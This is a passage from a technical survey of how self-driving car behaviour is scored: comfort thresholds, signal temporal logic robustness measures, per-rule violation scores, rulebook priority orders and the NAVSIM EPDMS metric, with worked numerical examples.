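| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | none |

Numbers as specific as 4.89 and 8.37 suggest that nuPlan's developers took them from recordings of human driving, not from research on what passengers like. That would also explain why they are so high. In a study of everyday driving that de Winkel and colleagues cite, the 99th percentile of acceleration events was 2.85 m/s², and in their own recordings from The Hague it was 2.2 m/s². Only rare events will therefore exceed a bound of 4.05 m/s². Standards for adaptive cruise control are similarly permissive. ISO 22179 allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed,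 and according to de Winkel and colleagues it gives no empirical grounds for these values.

The hard brake in the earlier example, at 4 m/s², is within the acceleration bound. It fails only on longitudinal jerk, and would pass every check if the braking took a full second to build up. Yet the simulator participants would probably have called it terrible. A full comfort score in these benchmarks therefore shows only that the car avoided extreme manoeuvres, not that passengers would enjoy the ride.

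NAVSIM's first comfort check, *history comfort*, joins the last 1.5 s of recorded motion to the 4 s that the planner proposes. It returns 1 if every sample is within all the bounds and 0 otherwise, so it can be written as an STL formula that begins with "always". The check is unsuitable for detecting motion sickness because the window covers only about one cycle of the slow sway that causes it.

The second check, *extended comfort*, compares each plan with the one before it. Where the two overlap in time, the root mean square difference between their accelerations may be at most 0.7 m/s², with similar limits for jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration. A planner that keeps changing its planned motion fails this check, even if each plan is smooth.

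NAVSIM's overall score, the EPDMS (explained in a later section), includes a weighted sum in which each comfort check has a weight of 2 out of 16 and progress along the route has a weight of 5. *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that such a sum allows trade-offs between comfort and progress. For example, a plan that fails history comfort can make up for it with a progress score that is 0.4 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

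### What the formulas omit

The measures so far depend only on how the car moves, but the same movement can feel different to different passengers. Someone who sees a red light expects the car to brake, while someone reading a book does not. The participants in the simulator study had their eyes closed, and they said that being unable to predict the motion was itself uncomfortable. De Winkel and colleagues expect that a view of the road would reduce discomfort where it lets people anticipate the motion, so their thresholds may be too strict for passengers looking out of the window.

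The same problem affects measures of motion sickness. *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* points out that existing measures leave out vision, anticipation, which way passengers face and how far they recline. These measures also predict how many people will vomit, but milder sickness matters more for cars and may depend differently on frequency and acceleration.

The bounds also depend on passengers' seating and activity. Research on Swedish trains found that walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, followed by standing and then seated ones. In a car with rear-facing seats, braking presses passengers into their seats, so the limits for forward and backward acceleration should be swapped. An evaluator could add such conditions to a formula, but only if the trace records how each passenger is sitting.

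A ride can also feel dangerous without any strong acceleration. In the van episode the car brakes and speeds up gently. Judging by the overhang column, its lateral acceleration reaches about 0.9 m/s² as it returns to its lane, just below the "so-so" limit. But it passes within 0.8 m of the van at 25 km/h, which may worry a passenger on that side more than the swerve. Engineers at Motional, a robotaxi developer, say that jerk and acceleration are easy to measure, but that a comfortable sideways distance depends on the surroundings, such as a concrete wall next to the car. They add that 35 mph can feel much faster on a narrow road lined with parked cars. The clearance rules from the previous section could cover some of this if they used larger thresholds for comfort than for safety.

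Finally, comfort varies between passengers and situations. According to ISO 2631, people may find a vibration unacceptable in one situation and exhilarating in another. Any single bound therefore reflects a decision about how many passengers to satisfy. In the Swedish trains, 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a lateral acceleration of 0.84 m/s², and 50% did at 1.18 m/s². Either value is defensible as a limit, and a specification could state the acceptable share of uncomfortable passengers.

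### Emergency braking

A comfort rule that applies at all times will sometimes penalise the right decision. If a child steps into the road 18 m ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more to stop in time, even if it reacts instantly. Braking at the "so-so" limit of 1.13 m/s² would take 64 m. Under the constants used in the previous section, RSS's proper response to a short gap can also require braking hard enough to violate the comfort formula.

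The usual solution is to give comfort a low priority. In the default rulebook of Chang and colleagues, comfort and progress rank below all the other groups of rules, although neither was part of their comparison with human preferences. A car that brakes hard and stops in front of a child ranks above one that brakes gently and hits the child. A car that brakes just as hard for no reason ranks below one that drives on smoothly, because the braking does not improve its results on the higher-priority rules. This works well for comparing drives, but the evaluator cannot tell from a broken comfort rule in a single drive whether the braking was justified. That requires another drive for comparison or a separate rule about unnecessary braking.

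Another solution is to put the exception in the formula. One of the rules that Xiong and colleagues learned from human driving is

G(safe TTC) → G(comfortable)

where "safe TTC" means that the time to collision is long enough. The rule requires comfort only if the time to collision stays safe throughout, so a single dangerous moment suspends it for the whole plan. That matters little for plans lasting 4 s. For a ten-minute drive it would be far too generous, because one close call would excuse every other jolt. A version for longer drives could use H, "at every moment in the past interval":

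G( H[0 s, 3 s] (safe TTC) → comfortable )

This suspends the comfort rule during a dangerous moment and for three seconds afterwards, because the car may still be braking after the time to collision has returned to a safe level. Both versions also excuse a driver who caused the danger by following too closely, so they need a separate rule on safe distances.

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of exception in NAVSIM, whose score ignores a violation if the human driver in the same scene also committed it. If the human had to brake hard for a child, a planner that does the same keeps its history comfort score. But the exception covers the whole check, so a planner that swerved violently in that scene would also keep its score. According to Autoware, extended comfort has no such exception because it measures whether the planner's successive plans are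 consistent.

Comfort does not always come last in practice. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Their default rulebook would rank that drive below one that went straight through the puddle, even if the road was empty. Many passengers would probably disagree with that ranking, and a trace of positions and speeds might not even show that there was a puddle.

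## Measuring how badly a rule is broken

A monitor that returns only true or false gives the same result for a car doing 51 km/h in a 50 km/h zone as for one doing 90. To rank drives, an evaluator also needs each drive's robustness, the amount by which it met or broke the rule. Chang and colleagues credit this measure to Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010).

### Computing robustness

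Each predicate has a *margin* at each moment, which is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. For "speed < 50" the margin is 50 minus the speed. The robustness ρ of a larger formula follows from the robustness of its parts:

ρ(μ, t) = margin of μ at time t

ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)

ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) )

ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂, t) = max( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) )

ρ(G[a, b] φ, t) = smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b

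ρ(F[a, b] φ, t) = largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b

"Always" is thus an "and" over time, and "eventually" is an "or" over time. For "until", the monitor considers each moment at which φ₂ could take over from φ₁ and finds the lowest value among φ₂ at that moment and φ₁ up to then. The result is the highest of these lowest values.

Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and a car's speeds at four samples are 48, 49, 53 and 49 km/h. The margins are 2, 1, −3 and 1 km/h, so the robustness of "the speed is always below 50" is −3 km/h. A car that drives at 52 km/h throughout has a robustness of −2 km/h.

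The monitor evaluates a nested formula from the inside outwards, as it does when checking only whether the formula is true or false. The rule in the van episode was that whenever the car is over the line, it must be back in its lane within 3 seconds. The margin for being in the lane is the negative of the overhang.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
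| Margin for being in the lane (m) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Largest margin in the next 3 s (m) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

"If over the line, then back within 3 s" means "in the lane now, or in the lane within 3 s". Its value is therefore the larger of the two rows, which here is the lower row at every time. The outer "always" takes the smallest value in that row, −0.5 m.

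*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) calls this measure *sound* because a positive value means that the drive satisfies the formula and a negative value means that it violates it. A value of zero is inconclusive. The verdict is correct as long as the error in every margin is smaller than the absolute value of the robustness. For example, a robustness of −3 km/h still proves a violation if the speed sensor reads up to 2 km/h too high.

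### What a single moment hides

In the speed example, the car that briefly reached 53 km/h ranks worse than the one that was speeding the whole time. Adding up the excess over all samples reverses the order, giving 3 for the brief excess and 8 for the steady one. As with the comfort measures, either ranking could be right, depending on why the limit exists. The peak speed matters more if a child might run out at any moment, and the total excess matters more if the limit is there to reduce noise.

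One moment determines a drive's robustness, so the measure also ignores everything the driver does better or worse at other times. Suppose the car in the van episode is already 0.8 m over the line, and a planner is comparing ways to continue. Returning to the lane at once and staying out for another minute both have a robustness of −0.8 m for "stay in the lane". Halder and colleagues, whose planner looks for the drive that breaks its rules least, tested this on 21 hand-made trajectories around a broken-down vehicle. Partway through the manoeuvre, the 11 trajectories that turned back towards the lane all had the same robustness.

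One bad moment in a finished drive caps the robustness of an "always" rule. That robustness can only stay the same or fall as the drive gets longer, so a long drive tends to look worse than a short one by the same driver.

Robustness can also measure the wrong quantity. The car in the van episode returned to its lane one second too late, but the result is −0.5 m, which is how far it was over the line when the time limit started. If it had returned two seconds or a minute late, with the same overhang of 0.8 m, the result would be −0.8 m in both cases.

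The units cause another problem when a formula combines several quantities, because the choice of unit can change which quantity determines the result for the same driving. Suppose a rule requires a speed below 50 km/h and a gap of at least 2 m, and a car is 3 km/h too fast and 1 m too close. With speed in km/h, the margins are −3 and −1, so the speed determines the result. With speed in m/s, they are −0.83 and −1, so the gap does.

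Mehdipour and colleagues avoid mixing units by rescaling every signal to the range from −1 to 1. This requires a minimum and a maximum for each signal, and the choice affects the result. If speeds range from 0 to 100 km/h and gaps from 0 to 50 m, the margins under their definition are −0.03 for speed and −0.02 for the gap. If the speed range goes up to 250 km/h, the speed margin becomes −0.012 and the gap determines the result again. Rescaling makes the margins comparable, but choosing the ranges still means deciding how many km/h are as bad as a metre.

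Some predicates, such as "the car is past the van", are yes-or-no labels with no useful margin, so the monitor has to assign them either an arbitrary value or ±∞.

### Averages and other repairs

The obvious repair is to average the margins over time, but a plain average can hide a violation. For speeds of 48, 49, 53 and 49 km/h, the average margin is +0.25 km/h, although the car broke the limit. *Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness*, which Mehdipour and colleagues introduced, avoids this by treating violations and compliance separately. With η for the rescaled value at each of N samples, the value of an "always" formula is

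(1/N) Σ min(η, 0), if any η is zero or negative

( Π (1 + η) )^(1/N) − 1, if every η is positive

The upper formula is an ordinary average in which compliant moments count as zero. It gives −0.75 km/h for the brief excess and −2 km/h for the steady one, after conversion back to km/h. The lower formula is a geometric mean, which reflects how well the car complied at every sample. If one car drives at 49 km/h throughout and another at 40, 40, 40 and 49 km/h, both have a standard robustness of 1 km/h. With speeds rescaled from the range 0 to 100 km/h, AGM robustness is 0.01 for the first and 0.077 for the second. "And" uses the same formulas over the parts of a rule, and "or" and "eventually" use their mirror images.

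AGM robustness has the same sign as standard robustness, so it is still sound, but its size no longer works as a tolerance and is a poor guide to how close a compliant driver came to breaking the rule. The car with a value of 0.077, equivalent to 7.7 km/h, would break the limit if it went just over 1 km/h faster at the last sample. The value also jumps when a drive becomes a violation. That car scores about 0.074 if its last speed is 49.9 km/h and −0.00025 if it is 50.1 km/h.

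Averaging also makes a violation look smaller when the car complies for longer. One sample at 53 km/h scores −0.75 in a recording of four samples but −0.005 in a recording of 600. An evaluator could average over only the moments of violation, but the brief excess would then score −3 and the steady one −2, as with standard robustness.

The same dilution occurs across the parts of a rule. Halder and colleagues give the example of two specifications joined by "and", one with a value of −100 and the other with 0.1. A related average-based measure returns −50, because it counts the satisfied specification as zero and averages the two. Adding more specifications that the car satisfies would make the violation look even smaller. With AGM robustness, the value also depends on where the brackets are placed. If A has a value of −0.6 and the car satisfies B and C, then "A and B and C" has the value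 −0.2, but "A and (B and C)" has −0.3. Under standard robustness, both are −0.6.

Mehdipour and colleagues describe some earlier measures that average only over time and keep the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". They regard this as incomplete, but it may be better for evaluation because it prevents good behaviour on one rule from compensating for bad behaviour on another.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta extended their measure to continuous signals in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019). Averages over time do not depend on the recording's sampling rate.

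Other measures fall between the worst moment and the average. The table shows several of them for the speed example, with the minus signs left out. Halder and colleagues collected all of the definitions used except the plain sum.

| Measure | 48, 49, 53, 49 km/h | 52, 52, 52, 52 km/h | Worse drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 3 | 2 | brief excess |
| Sum of the excess | 3 | 8 | steady excess |
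| Average excess | 0.75 | 2 | steady excess |
| Share of samples in violation | 0.25 | 1 | steady excess |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | 1.5 | 2 | steady excess |
| Power mean, exponent 4 | 2.12 | 2 | brief excess |
| Smooth minimum, β = 1 | 3.04 | 3.39 | steady excess |
| Smooth minimum, β = 10 | 3.00 | 2.14 | brief excess |

The *power mean* raises each excess to a power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and a very large exponent gives approximately the largest excess. In this example the order changes at an exponent of about 3.4. By choosing the exponent, the evaluator decides how much a brief, large violation counts compared with a long, small one, but there is no mathematical basis for deciding which exponent is right.

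The *smooth minimum* has a different purpose. Planners often search for a better drive by making small changes to a plan, and under standard robustness a change at any moment except the worst one has no effect. The smooth minimum lets every moment contribute a little:

−(1/β) ln( e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βx_N) )

Here x₁ to x_N are the margins, and a larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. The approximation error can change whether the rule counts as broken. A car that drives at 49 km/h throughout has a margin of 1 at each of the four samples, but with β = 1 the result is −0.39, which looks like a violation. With β = 10 it is 0.86. An evaluator with a finished drive does not need smoothness and can use the exact minimum to avoid this error.

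None of these measures directly captures both the duration and the size of a violation. *Time robustness* measures only duration, by counting how long a predicate stays true or false. This was not enough for planning in tests by Halder and colleagues. When their planner used one version of it at a simulated intersection, the car moved aside for an ambulance, drove off the road and did not return to its lane.

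They propose *space-left-time robustness*, which combines size and duration within each predicate and keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum everywhere else. At each moment of a violation, it adds the size of the margin to a weight w times the share of the recording that has passed since the violation began. It then uses the largest of these sums. In the speed example, the brief excess gives 3 km/h whatever the weight, because it lasts for only one sample. The steady excess gives 2 + w, so it ranks worse if w is above 1 km/h. In their driving experiments, w was 15 and each plan had 15 steps of 0.2 s, so one more step outside the lane counted as much as another metre of deviation.

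This measure could distinguish between the trajectories around the broken-down vehicle, as could the power mean and the average excess. Computing it for the lane rule took about twice as long as computing standard robustness, but total planning time rose by only about 6%. The test shows that these measures respond to differences between drives, but not that they rank drives as a person would.

Halder and colleagues also sort violations into steps. They argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. If the first step covers anything up to 5 km/h, the brief and the steady excess in the example are equally bad under standard robustness. Steps keep trivial differences from deciding a comparison, except at the boundaries, where 54.9 and 55.1 km/h fall into different steps. They used 31 steps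 for most rules and only one for collisions, so every collision counted the same.

### Violation scores for individual rules

*Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (Halder, Homburger and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways planners can use robustness. They can maximise it, which rewards a car for driving at 30 km/h instead of 45 under a limit of 50, or they can penalise only negative values. A violation score is closer to the second approach because it is meant to rank violations, and it doesn't have to come from the STL formula. Chang and colleagues wrote a separate score for each of their rules, where a positive number means a violation.

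For some rules the score is just standard robustness with the sign reversed. If the required clearance is 2 m and the smallest gap was 0.5 m, the score is 1.5. For others, robustness would miss something important. The rule on staying within the drivable area requires the car's whole outline to be on it, and a natural measure of violation is the area of the outline that is not. But once the whole car has left the road, this area stays the same however far it goes. Chang and colleagues therefore add the square of the distance between the car and the drivable area:

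score = largest value over the drive of (area outside + distance²)

For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the score is about 4 if half of the car is off the road, 8.1 if all of it is just outside, and 33.1 if it is 5 m from the edge. Squaring the distance also gives both terms the same unit, square metres. The score does not depend on what is beside the road, so driving 5 m into an empty field counts the same as driving 5 m into a playground.

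The formulas for collisions require only that the outlines of two road users never overlap. The amount of overlap is a poor measure of harm, so the scores use kinetic energy, ½mv². For a collision with another vehicle, the score adds the energy that each vehicle loses. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 10 m/s and they move on together at 5 m/s. If a gain counts as a negative loss, the score is 37.5 kJ, the energy that deforms the cars. At an impact speed of 20 m/s, the score is 150 kJ.

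For a vulnerable road user, the score adds the energy the ego vehicle loses to the energy the person gains. If the same car hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 m/s, and the two again move on together, the score is about 10.4 kJ. That is less than a third of the score for hitting the stationary car, although the pedestrian is far more likely to die. Scores can therefore be compared only within one rule, and the order of priority has to give the pedestrian more weight. The scores also don't show who was at fault, since on the same assumptions a stationary ego vehicle that another car hits at 10 m/s also gets 37.5 kJ.

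The scores also differ in how they combine the moments of a drive:

| Rule | Quantity at each moment | Over the whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | area outside plus squared distance | largest |
| Correct side of the road | area on the wrong side | sum |
| Speed limit | excess speed, squared | largest |
| Clearance to vehicles | missing distance | largest, or sum as an alternative |
| Lane keeping | 1 if any part of the car is outside its lane | sum |
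| Reaching the destination | area outside the target plus squared distance | smallest |

If the car in the van episode is 4.5 m long and parallel to the road, it scores about 13 m² for the correct side of the road and 4 for lane keeping. If it overhung by only 0.1 m at the same four samples, it would score 1.8 m² for the correct side but still 4 for lane keeping. As with the comfort sums, these scores can be compared between drives only if the sampling rate is the same.

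Chang and colleagues use clearance to show what the choice between the largest value and the sum means. Suppose again that the required clearance is 2 m. One car passes a parked vehicle at 0.5 m for a single sample, and another drives along a row of parked vehicles at 1.6 m for ten samples. By the largest violation, the single close pass is worse, at 1.5 against 0.4. By the sum, driving along the row is worse, at 4.0 against 1.5. The largest violation seems the better default here, since a collision takes only a moment and 1.6 m leaves plenty of room. (A later section covers how such choices affect agreement with human judgement.)

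Anyone who copies these scores should check them first. For time to collision with other vehicles, Chang and colleagues print a score based on how far the ego vehicle's acceleration exceeds a threshold. The same score appears for the preceding rule, which requires the ego vehicle to brake when it is approaching a vulnerable road user, so this is probably a copying error. As printed, a car that closes in on another at constant speed would get the same score whether the time to collision fell to 2.9 s or 0.5 s. By analogy with their rule for vulnerable road users, the intended score is presumably

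largest value over the drive of (required TTC − actual TTC)

With a required TTC of 3 s, this gives 0.1 s and 2.5 s. The benchmark's software may already use this version. Scoring two drives that differ only in how badly they break the rule would reveal the error in a new implementation, because the worse drive should get the higher score.

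## Combining many rules into one verdict

Checking a drive against many rules gives a separate violation score for each, in units such as square metres, joules or km/h. An evaluator has to combine these scores to say which of two drives was better. A *rulebook* ranks the rules, so doing better on a lower-ranked rule can't make up for doing worse on a higher-ranked one. A *weighted score* adds up the weighted results, which allows such trade-offs.

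### Comparing drives with a rulebook

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. In their definition, a rule gives each drive a number, which is zero if the drive complies and larger for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order, which need not rank every pair of rules. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if

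for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, wherever x does worse, it must do better on a more important rule. If the rules form a single ranking from top to bottom (a *total order*), the highest rule on which the drives differ determines which is better. This is called *lexicographic* order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

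One of their examples has four possible drives for a car with an obstacle in its lane:

| Drive | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | longer than a |
| c | no | yes | no | longer than b |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Not being blocked ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between these two, with neither outranking the other. Drive a is the worst because it is the only one that gets stuck. Drive c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Drive b is *incomparable* with both c and d, because b is too close to the obstacle, c and d cross the lane boundary, and all three satisfy the higher rule of not being blocked.

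Incomparable drives cannot be treated as equal, because if b were equal to both c and d, then c and d would also be equal, but c is better. An evaluator who needs a complete ranking therefore has to decide whether lane keeping or clearance takes priority. Putting lane keeping first gives the order b, c, d, a, and putting clearance first gives c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave such priorities open. They want public regulation to set the ones that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers to set the rest.

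Giving two rules the same rank may not make two drives comparable either, because one drive then ranks above the other only if it does at least as well on both rules. Whoever writes the rulebook can resolve this by merging the two rules into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. A rulebook can therefore contain weighted scores that each cover a few rules. One of nuTonomy's experiments merged a penalty for changing lanes near an intersection with a penalty for turning away from the lane's direction, and changing their relative weights changed the path the planner chose.

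Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing preference: adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A city could make these changes to a national rulebook without overturning any of its verdicts, but inserting a rule higher up might overturn some.

A strict order can favour a faster collision over a slower one. In another of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m in front of the ego vehicle, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The ego vehicle is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 m to stop. If all collisions count alike, the best plan is to swerve into the opposite lane, where there is more room to brake and the impact is slower. If avoiding collisions that are the ego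 vehicle's fault takes priority over avoiding others, the best plan is to stay in the lane and hit the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Under the same order, a light scrape that was the ego vehicle's fault would count as worse than a severe crash that was not.

### Turning the order into a number

A rulebook compares drives in pairs, but a program that searches for bad drives usually needs one number for each drive. Chang and colleagues use the *error value*, which they introduced in earlier work. Each rule has the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. In their example, the four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that breaks the top rule (no collision) and one of the bottom rules (clearance on the right) has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9, while a drive that breaks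 every rule except the top one has an error value of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Because the weights are powers of two, each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. If the rulebook is a total order, comparing error values is therefore the same as comparing drives lexicographically by which rules they broke. But the error value doesn't depend on how badly a drive broke a rule.

The weighting also compares, somewhat arbitrarily, drives that the rulebook leaves incomparable. In the obstacle example, lane keeping and clearance each have one rule below them, so both weigh 2. If someone adds a comfort rule that ranks below clearance but is not ranked against lane keeping, clearance weighs 4. Passing too close then becomes worse than crossing the lane boundary, although nobody has decided that clearance matters more.

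The planner by Halder and colleagues uses a total order and keeps the severity of each violation. They point out that under exact lexicographic comparison, a drive with violation scores of 3.005 and 100 on two rules beats one with scores of 3.006 and 2, because the difference of 0.001 on the first rule decides the result. This weakness is one reason they sort violations into steps before comparing them.

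The steps also make it possible to give each drive a single number. Each rule gets its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, avoiding collisions ranks above progress, and progress above lane keeping. Collisions have one step, progress has six and lane keeping has three, which take one, three and two digits. The number is therefore 32 times the collision step, plus 4 times the progress step, plus the lane step:

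| Drive | Collision | Progress | Lane | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

With exact values instead of steps, the drive that gets furthest would rank ahead of the drive with the number 6 because of its small lead in progress. Both are in the same progress step, so the lane rule determines their order instead. If every rule had only one step, the number would equal the error value.

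In 10,000 random test problems, finer steps brought the results closer to exact lexicographic order. This is useful for a planner meant to approximate that order, but an evaluator may prefer coarser steps. Even coarse steps still separate a tiny violation from none, because step 0 is reserved for drives that fully comply. If a car 1 cm over the line should count as in its lane, the rule itself needs a tolerance.

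### Grouping the rules

A priority order becomes difficult to write as the number of rules grows. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019, for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

Even the 19 rules of Chang and colleagues have more than 10³⁵ possible partial orders, in which some pairs of rules may be unranked. The total orders number about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, which is still too many to go through, and most would be hard to justify. Chang and colleagues therefore designed the *Hierarchical Rulebook*, which ranks groups of rules. If one group ranks above another, every rule in it takes precedence over every rule in the other. Within a group, the rules may have equal rank or follow a simple principle, such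 as putting vulnerable road users first.

They sort their rules into seven groups:

| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | protecting road users from direct harm |
| Road compliance | keeping to the structure of the road |
| Safety-enhancing | making traffic safer and smoother, even where breaking the rule poses no immediate danger |
| Social interpretability | being predictable for other road users |
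| Precautionary measures | reducing risks that could arise later |
| Progress | getting to the destination |
| Passenger comfort | driving smoothly |

The first five groups are in order of priority, and progress and comfort rank below them. This default order agreed with human preferences in about 81% of comparisons (discussed in a later section). Seven groups can be ranked without ties in only 5,040 ways, and a person can discuss whether comfort should ever outrank road compliance without considering each rule separately.

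Chang and colleagues expect the right order to depend on the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road compliance, so that it can drive against traffic for a short distance. At a busy intersection, being predictable may matter more than usual, and a car with weak brakes needs more emphasis on precautionary and safety-enhancing rules. This partly answers the objection of Vaz Alves and Schwammberger that no single order is right everywhere. But someone still has to choose the order for each drive, preferably before seeing the result, because choosing it afterwards would make almost any drive easy to excuse.

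### Weighted scores

When objectives are combined using weights, a large enough gain on one can compensate for a loss on another. If a metre of missing clearance counts as much as ten seconds of delay, a drive that passes a metre too close but saves eleven seconds can score better than one that keeps the required clearance. Driving benchmarks, including nuPlan, CommonRoad and NAVSIM, commonly combine their objectives this way.

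Halder and colleagues object to weighted sums because suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and people easily misinterpret them. They also note that weighted sums can never select some compromises. Suppose three drives violate two rules by 10 and 0, by 0 and 10, and by 6 and 6. With equal weights the totals are 10, 10 and 12. Shifting weight from one rule to the other only lowers the total of one of the extreme drives, so no choice of weights favours the balanced drive. A strict priority order also selects one of the extreme drives.

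A score can also combine the two approaches, allowing trade-offs among some rules while violations of others reduce the whole result. One example is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced for the second version of NAVSIM. The Predictive Driver Model is a rule-based planner that generates candidate plans and scores them (*DriveFuture*, 2026), and NAVSIM adopted this kind of scoring as its benchmark metric.

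### EPDMS and its parts

EPDMS typically evaluates a plan for the next 4 s. It has nine parts, each with a value from 0 to 1:

| Part | Condition for full marks | Possible values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | causes no collision | 0, ½, 1 | multiplied |
| Drivable area (DAC) | stays on the drivable area | 0, 1 | multiplied |
| Driving direction (DDC) | stays out of oncoming lanes | 0, ½, 1 | multiplied |
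| Traffic lights (TLC) | does not cross at red | 0, 1 | multiplied |
| Ego progress (EP) | gets as far as a reference planner | 0 to 1 | weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | keeps enough time | 0, 1 | weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | stays near the middle of the lane | 0, 1 | weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | moves smoothly, including the recent past | 0, 1 | weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | is consistent with the neighbouring plan | 0, 1 | weight 2 |

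The score is

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

If any multiplied part is zero, the whole score is zero. A plan that crosses a red light on an empty road therefore scores the same as one that runs over a pedestrian, whereas a rulebook could rank the collision as worse. A plan that doesn't move but is otherwise perfect gets 11/16, or about 0.69.

The driving-direction check measures how far the car travels in oncoming lanes within one second, excluding intersections. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), which describes a planner evaluated on NAVSIM, the score is 1 for less than 2 m, ½ for 2 m to less than 6 m, and 0 for 6 m or more. The score therefore depends mostly on speed. A car that drives on the wrong side at 1.9 m/s for the whole plan scores 1, while a car that spends a single second there at 6 m/s scores 0.

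Ego progress compares the distance the plan covers with the distance covered by a reference planner called PDM-Closed. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give the formula as

EP = min(1, distance / reference distance)

The check does not use this ratio if the reference distance is below 5 m, because it would be unstable.

When the human driver also failed a check, NAVSIM sets the plan's value for that check to 1. This filter applies to every part of the score except extended comfort. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it is meant to reduce the effect of annotation errors and to avoid penalising justified manoeuvres, such as briefly using the opposite lane to pass a stationary obstacle.

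Published scores are not always comparable. An early version of the evaluation software had a bug in this filter, and *DriveFuture* reports results from before and after the fix under separate names. When extended comfort cannot be computed for a scene, its term is dropped and the remaining weights are rescaled, as *Latent-WAM++* (2026) explains, so the divisor becomes 14. On navhard, a stricter test, the final score is the original scene's score multiplied by a combined score for synthetic variations of that scene, according to *MomADv2* (2026).

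### Lane keeping as a formula

EPDMS is written as program code, but some of its parts are easy to express in STL. Lane keeping fails if the car is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for more than 2 s. The aim, according to *Drive-JEPA* (2026), is to discourage lingering between lanes and hesitant attempts to change lane. The check leaves out intersections, where the annotated centre lines may be unreliable, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes. For a 4 s plan, the check is roughly

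G[0 s, 2 s] F[0 s, 2 s] (|offset| ≤ 0.5 ∨ at intersection)

For every moment in the first two seconds, the car must be near the centre or at an intersection at some point in the following two seconds. The "always" ends at 2 s because later windows would extend past the end of the plan. Without this limit, a plan that drifted off centre only in its last half second would fail, because "eventually" has to come true before the record ends. The formula and the code may differ by one sample at exactly 2 s.

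Writing the check in STL also gives each plan a robustness value. On a road without intersections, a plan that stays 0.55 m off centre throughout has a robustness of −0.05 m, and one that stays 1.5 m off centre has −1 m. EPDMS gives both plans 0 for lane keeping, but gives 1 to a plan that swings 1.5 m off centre and is back within half a metre of the centre after 1.9 s.

If all the multiplied parts are 1, failing lane keeping lowers the total score by 2/16 = 0.125. As with history comfort, this has the same effect as lowering the progress score by 2/5 = 0.4, or 16 m if the reference distance is 40 m. A plan that covers 40 m but fails lane keeping therefore scores the same as one that stays near the centre and covers only 24 m. When extended comfort is missing, the failure lowers the total by 2/14, or about 0.14, but is still equivalent to losing 0.4 of the progress score.

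### One pair of drives under both methods

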